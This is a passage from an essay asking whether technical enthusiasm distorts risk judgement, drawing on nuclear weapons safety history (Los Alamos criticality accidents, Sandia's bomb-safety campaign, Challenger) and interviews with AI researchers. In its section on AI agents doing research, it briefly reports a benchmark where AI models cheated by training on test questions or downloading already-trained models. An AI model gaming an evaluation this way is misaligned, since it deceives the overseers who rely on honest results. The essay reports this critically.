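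The two experimental tasks suggest that some kinds of safety work would suffer more than others. Reading logs, filling in incident reports and working through a checklist are like copying a phone book. Looking for a clever way to make a model misbehave is more like the game, and someone who has just left an absorbing problem may do it well. A lab full of enthusiasts could therefore be good at finding unusual failures but careless about recording ordinary ones.

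That prediction is based on students who spent about 15 minutes on a chore with nothing at stake. Shin and Grant note that they did not study more complex work. A technician who knows that a mistake with plutonium could kill someone has a strong reason to concentrate, even if the procedure is dull.

### Loyalty to an employer

The argument also depends on in-group identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied people who act unethically to help their employer. *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, a BYU News article from Bingham's university, gives examples such as selling unsafe products or shredding documents.

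The researchers expected employees who identified strongly with their company to be more willing to do such things. In two surveys covering hundreds of employees, they were surprised to find that identification alone did not have this effect. It made a difference among employees who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that someone who is treated well should give something back.

Later research found a weak overall link between identifying with an employer and acting unethically on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples totalling 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.188, so identification accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in such behaviour. The link was somewhat stronger among men. Length of service made no significant difference, although one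 might expect it to if loyalty gradually wore down people's standards.

Many people who break rules for a company may do so less out of loyalty than because they expect to gain something themselves. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) compared characteristics linked to helping others with those linked to self-interest across the published research. Ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative, their average with this behavior was 0.09 for characteristics linked to helping others and 0.33 for those linked to self-interest.

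This research is more relevant to why people stay silent about problems than to how they judge risks. Someone who hides a defect to protect an employer usually knows it exists. The weapons designers who thought their work was safe for the world were mostly not hiding anything. They also felt close to their fellow physicists, including Russian ones, and loyalty to a profession might have different effects from loyalty to a company.

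### How scientists differ on nuclear risk

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the opinions of 1,011 scientists and engineers, particularly on nuclear waste. Physicists, chemists and engineers, whose fields were closest to the technology, saw less risk in nuclear energy and the management of its waste than life scientists did.

This could be because enjoying nuclear physics makes nuclear power seem safer. It could also be because biologists think more about what radiation does to living tissue, or because physicists better understand how engineers contain it. We can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth.

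Some of the gap could also arise because more men than women become physicists. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* tested this with a postal survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. Men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women, and differences in scientific training did not explain it. But life scientists still saw more risk than physical scientists when the analysis controlled for sex, so the effects of sex and field were additive.

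Experts do not play down every risk in their own field. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts see less danger than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. If a general fondness for radiation shaped the experts' judgments, they would have rated all four risks lower. The public may be using the affect heuristic here, since people feel grateful for X-rays and uneasy about reactors. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, also found cases in which scientists were more worried than the public.

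*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that feelings affect scientists' judgments of risk as well as the public's, and that worldviews and values do too, especially when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is well beyond what anyone's expertise can settle, so these influences are probably strong when scientists estimate it.

### A gap without any change of mind

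If a survey found that the staff of an AI lab thought a catastrophe much less likely than other researchers did, that wouldn't by itself show that working there had made them complacent. An example with invented numbers illustrates why.

Imagine 1,000 AI researchers. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and half at 20 per cent. A lab offers each of them a job, and 60 per cent of the less worried half accept, but only 15 per cent of the more worried half do.

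| Estimate of catastrophe | All researchers | Take the job | Decline it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 20 per cent | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| **Average estimate** | **11 per cent** | **5.6 per cent** | **14.2 per cent** |

The average risk estimate inside the lab is about half the average for the whole field, and the average among people who declined the job is about two and a half times as high as among those who took it. Selection alone produces these differences, without any socialization, because nobody changed their mind.

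Socialization could produce almost the same result. If the lab hired people at random, their average estimate on arrival would be about 11 per cent. If working there then led each of them to halve their estimate, the average would fall to 5.5 per cent. Researchers could not distinguish the two labs with a single survey.

Selection can also make a lab more worried than its field. If the acceptance rates were reversed, because worried researchers wanted to join and make the technology safer, the lab's average would be 16.4 per cent. Whether selection raises or lowers the average depends on why people take the job, which could be studied by interviewing AI researchers.

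A lab's average risk estimate can affect its decisions even when it only reflects who works there. The lab where 300 of the 375 staff put the risk at 2 per cent could easily vote differently from the whole field on whether to go ahead with a dangerous project, though every member of staff might be reasoning as honestly as before. Training them to recognise their own biases would not change this, because the people who disagree work somewhere else.

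### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether enjoying their work leads AI researchers to judge it less dangerous. The experiments on risk varied what people read about a technology, and those on interest measured accuracy and boredom. Surveys of scientists compared people in different fields, but a person's field only roughly indicates how much they enjoy their work.

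A lab could run a fairer test by randomly assigning researchers who are between projects to either an absorbing problem or a routine one. Before starting and again after several months, all of them would read the same evidence about a hazard and privately estimate the risk. Random assignment would rule out selection, because the two groups would start alike on average. If the researchers with the absorbing problem lowered their estimates more, enjoyment would be a plausible cause, provided the two projects brought similar pay and prestige.

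Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 participants in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting an effect as small as the weakest significant one in the original experiment. With two groups of that size, the test would need nearly 300 researchers. Few labs could spare that many, so several companies would probably have to run it together.

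## Did enthusiasm make the weapons laboratories less safe?

Accident investigations are also useful evidence because they usually record what people did and in what order. Two physicists at Los Alamos died after doing experiments by hand that were later done by remote control, and one of them was known for his daring. But other enthusiasts at the laboratories looked for hazards and found them. The later failures at Los Alamos seem to have had more to do with managers, deadlines and habit than with love of physics.

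### Two deaths from experiments by hand

The physicists at Los Alamos had to know how close a piece of plutonium was to going critical, that is, sustaining a chain reaction. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and a material that reflects them back can turn a safe piece into a critical one. In 1945 and 1946 experimenters added the reflector by hand and listened to a counter that clicked faster as the plutonium got closer to critical. They called this "tickling the dragon's tail", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

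On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. Working alone at night broke the laboratory's safety rules, and the only other person in the room was a guard. Daghlian saw from a radiation counter that the last brick would make the core critical. As he pulled the brick back, he dropped it onto the stack. He knocked it away, but had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

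Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using two halves of a beryllium shell as the reflector. Spacers normally kept the halves from closing completely. Slotin had removed them and was holding the gap open with a screwdriver. It slipped, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. He pulled the halves apart but died nine days later, aged 35. The seven onlookers received doses that ranged from harmless to nearly lethal.

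Slotin knew the danger. He had sat at Daghlian's bedside, and the physicist Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned him he would be dead within a year if he kept doing the experiment that way. Colleagues remembered that he had once repaired an instrument under water inside a running reactor at Oak Ridge because he did not want to wait a day for the operators to shut it down.

By the spring of 1946 Slotin was tired of bomb work, although his behavior sounds like keenness overriding caution. He wrote in a letter that he had become involved in the Navy's coming nuclear tests "much to my disgust", because so few people who knew how to assemble a bomb were left. His use of the screwdriver may owe more to familiarity than to pleasure, since he had done the experiment many times without harm. The laboratory also let him choose the method, and nobody in the room stopped him.

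After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos banned critical experiments by hand. Raemer Schreiber, who had been in the room, helped design machines that operators controlled from a quarter of a mile away. The machines made a mistake much less likely to kill anyone, even if the experimenter was as bold as Slotin and pushed an experiment too far.

Other accidents of this kind happened during dull work. In 1958 the chemist Cecil Kelley was stirring a vat of plutonium residue at Los Alamos when it went critical, and he died about 35 hours later. At a Japanese fuel factory in 1999, two workers died after technicians put too much enriched uranium together. Company officials admitted encouraging shortcuts to raise output. In 2000, experts from Los Alamos and Russia reviewed 60 criticality accidents and concluded that the human element was "the dominant cause in all of the accidents", but people make mistakes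 when they are bored or hurried as well as when they are enthusiastic.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work out how to build a fission bomb. Edward Teller was already more interested in fusion. He asked whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and if enough of it stayed in the air, the reaction would spread around the world.

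Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, then in charge of the bomb physics. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and found assumptions he thought were unjustified.

Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air and how fast the air's electrons radiate energy away. The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out, as Bethe concluded it would.

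Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They deliberately chose assumptions that favoured ignition, such as a very high rate of reaction between nitrogen nuclei. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1. It was lowest, at about 1.6, at a temperature of more than a hundred billion degrees, which no bomb could produce over a large enough volume of air. At that temperature electrons would also lose energy to light by another route, so the real margin was wider. The three physicists still thought more work was desirable, because the argument was complicated and had few experiments behind it.

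This is a good example of enthusiasm helping safety. Teller wanted to know whether he could make nuclei fuse, so he was well placed to ask whether a bomb might also cause unwanted fusion. The danger was itself an interesting physics problem, and physicists could solve it without giving up the bomb.

Project scientists would have found it harder to accept that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere than that it couldn't. Everyone who did the calculation worked for the project, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report in August 1946, after five nuclear explosions. It is also unclear who decided how much risk was acceptable. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had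 ever been a real chance.

Bethe was right, but excellent physicists could be badly wrong about fusion. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, compares the ignition question with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers of that hydrogen bomb expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. They made this error even though they cared intensely about predicting the explosion correctly. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

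### Sandia's campaign for safer bombs

Between 1950 and 1968 the US military had 31 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, a single switch prevented one of them from exploding at full power. Crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 set off the bombs' conventional explosives and scattered plutonium.

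Sandia had for years put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at about one in a million. Bill Stevens, who became the first head of its nuclear safety department in 1968, found little evidence for the number. He also noticed that the requirement behind it was unclear about whether it applied to one weapon, one year or the whole stockpile. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance of at least one accidental explosion was about one in a hundred.

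The government set a stricter standard that year. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation could be at most one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident. Engineers could not test enough bombs to confirm such low odds, and no two crashes are alike, so Stevens wanted parts that would respond predictably in any crash.

Stan Spray led the group that burned, baked and crushed components to see how they failed. The group found that a circuit board, which normally blocks current, could conduct it once charred. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. Engineers therefore could not assume that a damaged bomb would stop working.

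By 1972 the Sandia engineers had three principles for dealing with this:

- **Isolation:** A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb. The only way through is a pair of robust switches called strong links.
- **Incompatibility:** The strong links close only in response to a special pattern of signals, which a fire, a lightning strike or a crossed wire is extremely unlikely to produce.
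- **Inoperability:** An essential part inside the barrier, called a weak link, fails at a lower temperature than the barrier does. A fire therefore disables the bomb before it can break down the isolation.

Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended a conventional explosive that was much harder to set off, which would probably have prevented the spread of plutonium at Palomares.

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports, which frightened him. He refused to approve any new design without the new safety features. The first bombs with these features entered the stockpile in 1976. He had no such power over older weapons, because the armed services already held them.

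Some of the resistance came from within Sandia. At a briefing in February 1974, managers objected that modifying old bombs would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes and would take money from research and development. The second objection is the clearest sign in this episode that interest in new technical work could hinder safety improvements, although the managers also had a reputation and a relationship with a military customer to protect.

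Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns in a letter to Washington in 1974. Officials responded by commissioning studies. The Air Force wanted weapons that were ready to use, and the military had some grounds for distrusting safety devices. Livermore had put one in a submarine warhead that made the Navy doubt that the weapon would work, and early electronic locks had batteries that ran down without warning. Cost mattered too. The White House budget office estimated that modifying the two most common Air Force bombs would take $360 million.

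Spray and his colleagues carried burned circuit boards into briefings to show officials what a fire could do. By 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people. In September 1980 a bomber carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Even after that fire, a programme begun in 1984 to modify one of the most worrying bombs ran out of money after a year.

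The decisive help came from people who outranked the engineers or did not depend on the laboratory. Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, led a 1988 review that criticised the delay. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's case and took it to the energy secretary, James Watkins, who raised it with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. Sandia had first identified the short-range attack missile's old warhead as a problem in 1974. Cheney took missiles with that warhead off bombers on alert in June 1990, after articles in The Washington Post in May, and made this permanent in December.

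Making a bomb fail safely was absorbing work. Spray's group had an open-ended problem, something to break and a result that surprised experts, and Spray went on to teach hundreds of engineers a year. Shin and Grant's experiments suggest that enthusiasts may do well at similar work, searching for unusual failures. The next sixteen years were largely spent repeating the same briefing to people who did nothing, and Peurifoy seems to have kept going because he feared an accident. Much of the public account of the campaign comes from the campaigners, many of whom Eric Schlosser interviewed for *Command and Control* (2013), so the officials who opposed them may have had better reasons than it suggests.

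### The shutdown of Los Alamos

In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos found two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director, Pete Nanos, a retired admiral, stopped all but critical work. *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) quotes him telling staff who thought compliance was a joke to "please resign now and save me the trouble". According to Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005), he called the laboratory's nuclear scientists "cowboys and buttheads". The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that some officials treated bumper stickers as further proof of a "cowboy culture".

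The disks had never existed. Someone had only entered bar codes for them, according to an Energy Department memo quoted by The Spokesman-Review. The deputy energy secretary, who wrote the memo, still considered the error a symptom of a wider failure to follow procedures. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2005), which oversees the weapons laboratories, called the safety weaknesses that came to light at the same time "of even greater concern". It cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory to $2.9 million, a third of the maximum.

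Nanos had better evidence for his view than the disks provided. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two near-fatal electrical incidents and a plutonium contamination in the year before the shutdown. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the twelve months to June 2004. Reviews during the shutdown identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, of which 430 needed attention before work could resume.

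The most relevant evidence on technical pleasure is a 2001 report to the laboratory's management, which found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their scientific accomplishment. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but had long thought them too cumbersome and not really necessary. People who love research may well resent whatever interrupts it. They may also be right that some of the rules are pointless, and we can't separate these explanations using a survey of their opinions.

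Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, thought that the numbers contradicted Nanos. He compared injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years of work, including those of contractors. In his reply to critics, Holian (2005), in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, gave these rates for 2003:

| Laboratory | Cases per 100 person-years |
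|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1.9 |
| Oak Ridge | 2.3 |
| Sandia | 3.2 |
| Livermore | 3.3 |

The injury rate at Los Alamos fell by about two-thirds, from 5.6 in 1997 to 2.0 in the first half of 2004. The shutdown did not lower it further. The average for the first nine months of 2004 was 2.5, which implies a rate of about 3.5 from July to September if people worked similar hours throughout. Holian blamed the rise on the stress of rushed deadlines, though staff under scrutiny may also have reported minor injuries they would once have ignored.

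These figures are good evidence that Los Alamos scientists were not unusually reckless in daily work. They are weak evidence about rare disasters, because a laboratory can prevent falls and acid burns while storing its plutonium too close together. Holian was also one of the people Nanos had insulted. He thought enjoying the work and working safely went together, and he complained that the shutdown had suspended the scientists' livelihoods, by which he meant "the reason that scientists are eager to get up in the morning".

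### Gusterson's defence of the scientists

In *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), Gusterson argued that officials had mistaken structural problems for a culture of arrogance, and that their reforms had done more harm than the scientists had.

Gusterson thought officials had taken one man's conduct for the habits of a whole institution. He traced the mistake to 1999, when newspapers reported that a Chinese-American scientist at Los Alamos had given weapons secrets to China. The scientist, Wen Ho Lee, spent 278 days in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges. He had copied secret computer codes, which Gusterson considered a serious offence and one designer compared to driving 80 miles an hour in a school zone. There was no evidence that colleagues did the same or that Lee had given the codes to a foreign country.

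Two disks did go missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and were later found behind a copying machine. Gusterson blamed the laboratory's layout. Its scientists worked across several mesas but had to return disks to a central store, so overdue disks were almost inevitable. Livermore had no such trouble, partly because much of its secret data travelled over secure cables. New rules multiplied after the disks disappeared. Gusterson found a senior warhead designer stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report in his safe, in case the last page fell off.

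He criticized the 2004 shutdown for doing great damage over an inventory error. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary from the article's publisher, puts the cost at $370 million. That figure is the NNSA's upper bound. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and GAO found neither figure accurate because nobody had tracked the time people spent on the shutdown. The shutdown also did not stop all work for months. Nearly nine-tenths of the laboratory's activities were low-risk, and almost all of those had resumed by mid-August.

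Nanos resigned in May 2005. A consortium of the engineering company Bechtel, other firms and the University of California took over the laboratory in 2006. According to the publisher's summary, the management fee rose tenfold, managers had less rapport with the scientists, and staff felt discouraged from raising concerns that could reduce their managers' bonuses. If so, a reform meant to make people follow safety rules gave managers a financial reason not to hear about problems.

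### The plutonium rods

Three months before Gusterson's article appeared, technicians at the Los Alamos plutonium building placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph how nice they looked, hoping to impress their bosses. The technician who arranged the rods did not have permission to use that workspace and ignored the posted limit on how much material it could hold. A few more rods nearby could have started a chain reaction.

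A supervisor returning from lunch noticed the rods and told a technician to move them apart. This was natural but dangerous, because hands and bodies reflect neutrons. The rules required everyone to leave and let specialists work out a safe approach. Doug Bowen, the laboratory's leading expert on criticality safety, got a call about 90 minutes later. He told the Center for Public Integrity that managers had worried about headlines.

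Pride in a well-made object certainly played a part in this accident, the only later one in which something like technical pleasure led directly to the danger. An Energy Department report concluded that the staff had become "de-sensitized" to the risk. But the supervisor and the senior official who let people keep working also broke the safety rules, and they had no photograph to take pride in.

Twelve of the 14 criticality-safety specialists then left within about a year and a half, frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they believed put profits first. In 2013 officials closed much of the plutonium operation, and parts of it stayed closed for nearly four years. In 2016 the laboratory broke the industry's criticality-safety rules three times as often as the Energy Department's 23 other nuclear sites combined.

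This supports Gusterson's complaint about the companies, which earned bonuses for meeting production deadlines. But the criticality-safety programme had already failed many industry standards in 2005, before the companies took over. "We couldn't prove we were safe", Bowen said of that period. Gusterson was wrong to treat carelessness at Los Alamos as mostly a stereotype. Nanos was also wrong to expect a shutdown and a lecture about attitudes to fix the problem, since the programme was still failing in the year his shutdown ended. In 2006 a federal safety board thought the laboratory needed more than 30 criticality engineers, but it had only ten, and changing other employees' attitudes would not have supplied the rest.

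The plutonium building still has safety problems. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that a fire in June 2026 was the fourth preventable one since 2023 in the building's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Most of the glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) blames the NNSA for cutting corners on safety to make bomb cores faster. This explanation, pressure to produce, would apply equally whether or not staff enjoyed the work.

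### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is about gradual desensitization. The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the launch schedule.

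After a flight in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had damaged a ring. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated. They decided that the ring still had a margin of safety and that a second ring would act as a backup, and they recommended flying again. The shuttle returned safely. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each decision went through formal reviews and made the next one easier.

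Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People see a sign that something is not working as designed, find a reasonable argument for tolerating it, and then treat it as the new standard. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather because cold might stiffen the rings. They had little data to prove it, and NASA managers questioned their reasoning. The manufacturer's managers then overruled the engineers.

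The organisational theorist Charles Perrow thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since the managers could overrule the engineers and did. The events of the night before the Challenger launch support his view, but the five years of earlier flights fit Vaughan's account better, because many of the engineers who worried that night had accepted O-ring damage before.

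The technicians with the plutonium rods fit Vaughan's description only partly, because they broke posted rules. The older bombs are a closer match. By the time Stevens took over nuclear safety at Sandia, 23 weapons had been in fires without a nuclear explosion. Even if each fire had carried a 3 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been an even chance of getting through all 23 without one, yet the record made it easy to conclude that fire was harmless.

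## Do researchers at frontier AI labs show the same pattern?

Researchers at frontier AI labs show part of the pattern. Some have described the pull of their work much as Oppenheimer did, and they have their own circles and shared justifications. But Livermore's designers were mostly sure that nobody would use their weapons, whereas many people at frontier AI labs say their work could be catastrophic. The main puzzle with AI is why people who see this danger keep building it.

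### The compulsive programmer

Worries about people who love computing too much are older than the AI companies. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (Weizenbaum, 1976) described young men who worked at computer consoles for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch and slept on cots near the machine. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist himself and had written ELIZA, an early chatbot.

He did not object to hard work. In his account, an ordinary professional programs to solve some other problem and may let somebody else operate the computer, while the compulsive programmer treats the problem mostly as an excuse to use the machine. The compulsive programmer is usually a superb technician, but he almost never documents a program once he has stopped working on it, so the computer centre depends on him to maintain it. When something fails, he may patch it until the visible trouble goes away. If his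 time at the console is running out, he makes one large change after another without recording them, and can destroy weeks of his own work.

The programmer's excitement peaks when his program misbehaves mysteriously and seems to be out of his control. He is confident that he can fix it, and he has some reason to be, because he wrote it. AI developers have less reason to be confident, because a model learns most of its behaviour in training rather than from code written line by line. Still, the same excitement could make someone a good safety researcher, because finding out why a model deceives people is a very hard debugging problem.

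This describes a type of programmer but gives no figures on how common it was. In a version printed a year earlier, Weizenbaum (1975) went much further and saw "no discontinuity" between the compulsive programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and technologists generally, with some exceptions. He thought they shared a need for control and certainty. His own description of the professional programmer counts against this, because the professional is also a technologist but gets his satisfaction from solving a real problem rather than from mastering the computer.

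### Hinton and the pull of discovery

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports a conversation that year at the Royal Society in London between Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligent AI. Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

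He set aside the respectable reasons and gave a less respectable one, so he was not rationalizing. He came close to admitting that the pleasure of research outweighed a harm he expected.

But Hinton also thought the AI they were discussing was far away, and did not expect it before 2070. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that for decades Hinton saw his research as part of a project that might succeed a century later. When he watched *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that it made neural networks look promising, even though the one in the film destroys the world. Someone who thinks a danger is that remote can enjoy the work without the pleasure distorting their judgement. This does not fully explain Hinton's attitude, though, because in 2015 he also believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse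 similar technology.

Money is a poor explanation for most of Hinton's career. He was a professor for three decades in a field that many colleagues considered a waste of time, and he was 65 when he sold his small company to Google for $44 million. His career is good evidence that interest in a problem can keep someone working on it for decades, but for most of that time he saw little danger in the work.

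In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself about his life's work with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023). He said in the same interview that when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technical sweetness, though he had stopped doing so.

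New evidence seems to have changed Hinton's mind. According to Rothman, Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, and he was astonished when it explained his pun about Fox News. Sincere people change their conclusions when the evidence changes. But Hinton was then 75 and had already done the work, so he also followed the order that Oppenheimer described, with success first and argument afterwards. The "normal excuse" fits him less well than it fits a researcher today. He had to convince the graduate students he was recruiting that neural networks were not a lost cause, which suggests that few others were about to do the same work.

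### When AI agents take over the research

Hinton and his students did their research themselves, but AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, which may change how much there is for people to enjoy. The Information found a good deal of anxiety among researchers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in the summer of 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told them that the company's researchers would soon spend as much on its coding agent as it spends on hiring researchers.

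In a reassuring talk called "What will be left for us to work on?", Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI lacked the creativity for major breakthroughs, so researchers would spend more time on ideas and less on running experiments. His argument looks weaker now. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

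If Narayanan is right about the division of labour, its effect will depend on what each researcher enjoyed about the work. When agents write the code, someone like Weizenbaum's professional loses little, but someone who loved the coding itself loses the best part of the job, unless directing a hundred agents turns out to be just as absorbing.

Some of the work left to people will be dull. At the conference, researchers presented a benchmark in which AI models had to improve other models. The AI models sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or downloading already-trained models. Somebody has to read the agents' logs to catch this, which is much like copying a phone book. Doing such checks all day may not make people more careful, since Shin and Grant's students also copied badly after a tedious task.

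The anxiety in Seoul doesn't show that researchers love their work, because people who expect a machine to replace them also fear for their income and standing.

### What researchers say when someone asks why

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has been asking AI researchers why they build something that frightens them. She described their answers in a 2026 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Each researcher worked at a frontier lab and talked to her off the record for about an hour. Some were her friends and others were acquaintances or strangers.

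One of her questions was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone said they had no idea, and most expected AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years. Some also put the chance that AI would kill everybody at around 10 per cent, which she says is not an unusual view at the labs. She then asked why they did the work. Their answers were of three main kinds:

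- **The benefits are vast.** This was probably the most common answer. If AI goes well, it could cure every disease, make goods very cheap and free people from demeaning jobs.
- **Somebody will build it anyway.** If one company drops out, the others will carry on. A careful person might therefore do more good inside a lab than outside.
- **They want a financial stake.** If AI is about to make most labour worthless, owning shares in an AI company could protect a family from falling into what people in Silicon Valley call the "permanent underclass".

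Sun thinks that the phrase is partly an edgy joke but that the fear behind it affects what people do. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the students in her year had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs. Some had picked dissertation topics that would help them get hired.

None of the three answers mentions love of the work, perhaps because Sun was asking people to justify themselves. Few would tell a writer that they accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because the research is fun. Livermore scientists also answered differently depending on the question, talking about lasers and teamwork when Gusterson asked why they had taken the job but about deterrence when he asked about ethics. To learn whether AI researchers enjoy their work, someone would have to ask them about an ordinary good day at work.

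A fourth attitude, which Sun calls rare, is closer to intellectual pleasure. A very influential person in AI told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. She suspects some people adopt this indifference simply because it makes a more interesting thought experiment.

Sun's sample was informal, and nobody can check her summary because the conversations were off the record. Nielsen has heard similar things. In 2023 he met a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who thought humanity had about a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI. When he asked why they worked there, the person said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen found this answer unusually stark. Other justifications he had heard seemed carefully thought out, but all too many struck him as self-serving or self-deceiving.

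### Companies and universities

A more systematic set of interviews found more worry inside the companies than in universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits and the rest of the technology industry.

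Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said it would make every other AI risk worse, or that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Those who felt little concern were mostly academics.

All the participants at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised worries about it themselves. Academics had often given the subject little thought, and one doctoral student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The open discussion at the companies differs from Livermore, where Gusterson found that scientists had no place to discuss their doubts together. But frequent discussion can also make a frightening subject feel ordinary,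 as Carol Cohn found among nuclear strategists.

In Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey on nuclear waste, scientists whose fields were closest to the technology saw less risk, but the people closest to AI seem to see more. A likely reason is that excitement and fear both depend on believing that the technology will work. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People who doubt that AI will ever be powerful have less reason to fear it. Enthusiasm and fear can therefore rise together, which the affect heuristic would not predict.

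Participants suggested both selection and socialization as causes of the divide. Some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. One researcher pointed to working in a lab and watching sceptics' arguments fail year after year. More sceptical participants replied that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their technology can do.

The sample was small and probably tilted towards people who worry. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers but interviewed only 25. They found ten of the 25 through referrals and through contacts from an AI safety training programme. They asked about risks and governance, not enjoyment, so their interviews can't show whether people who love the work worry less.

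### A community that crosses company lines

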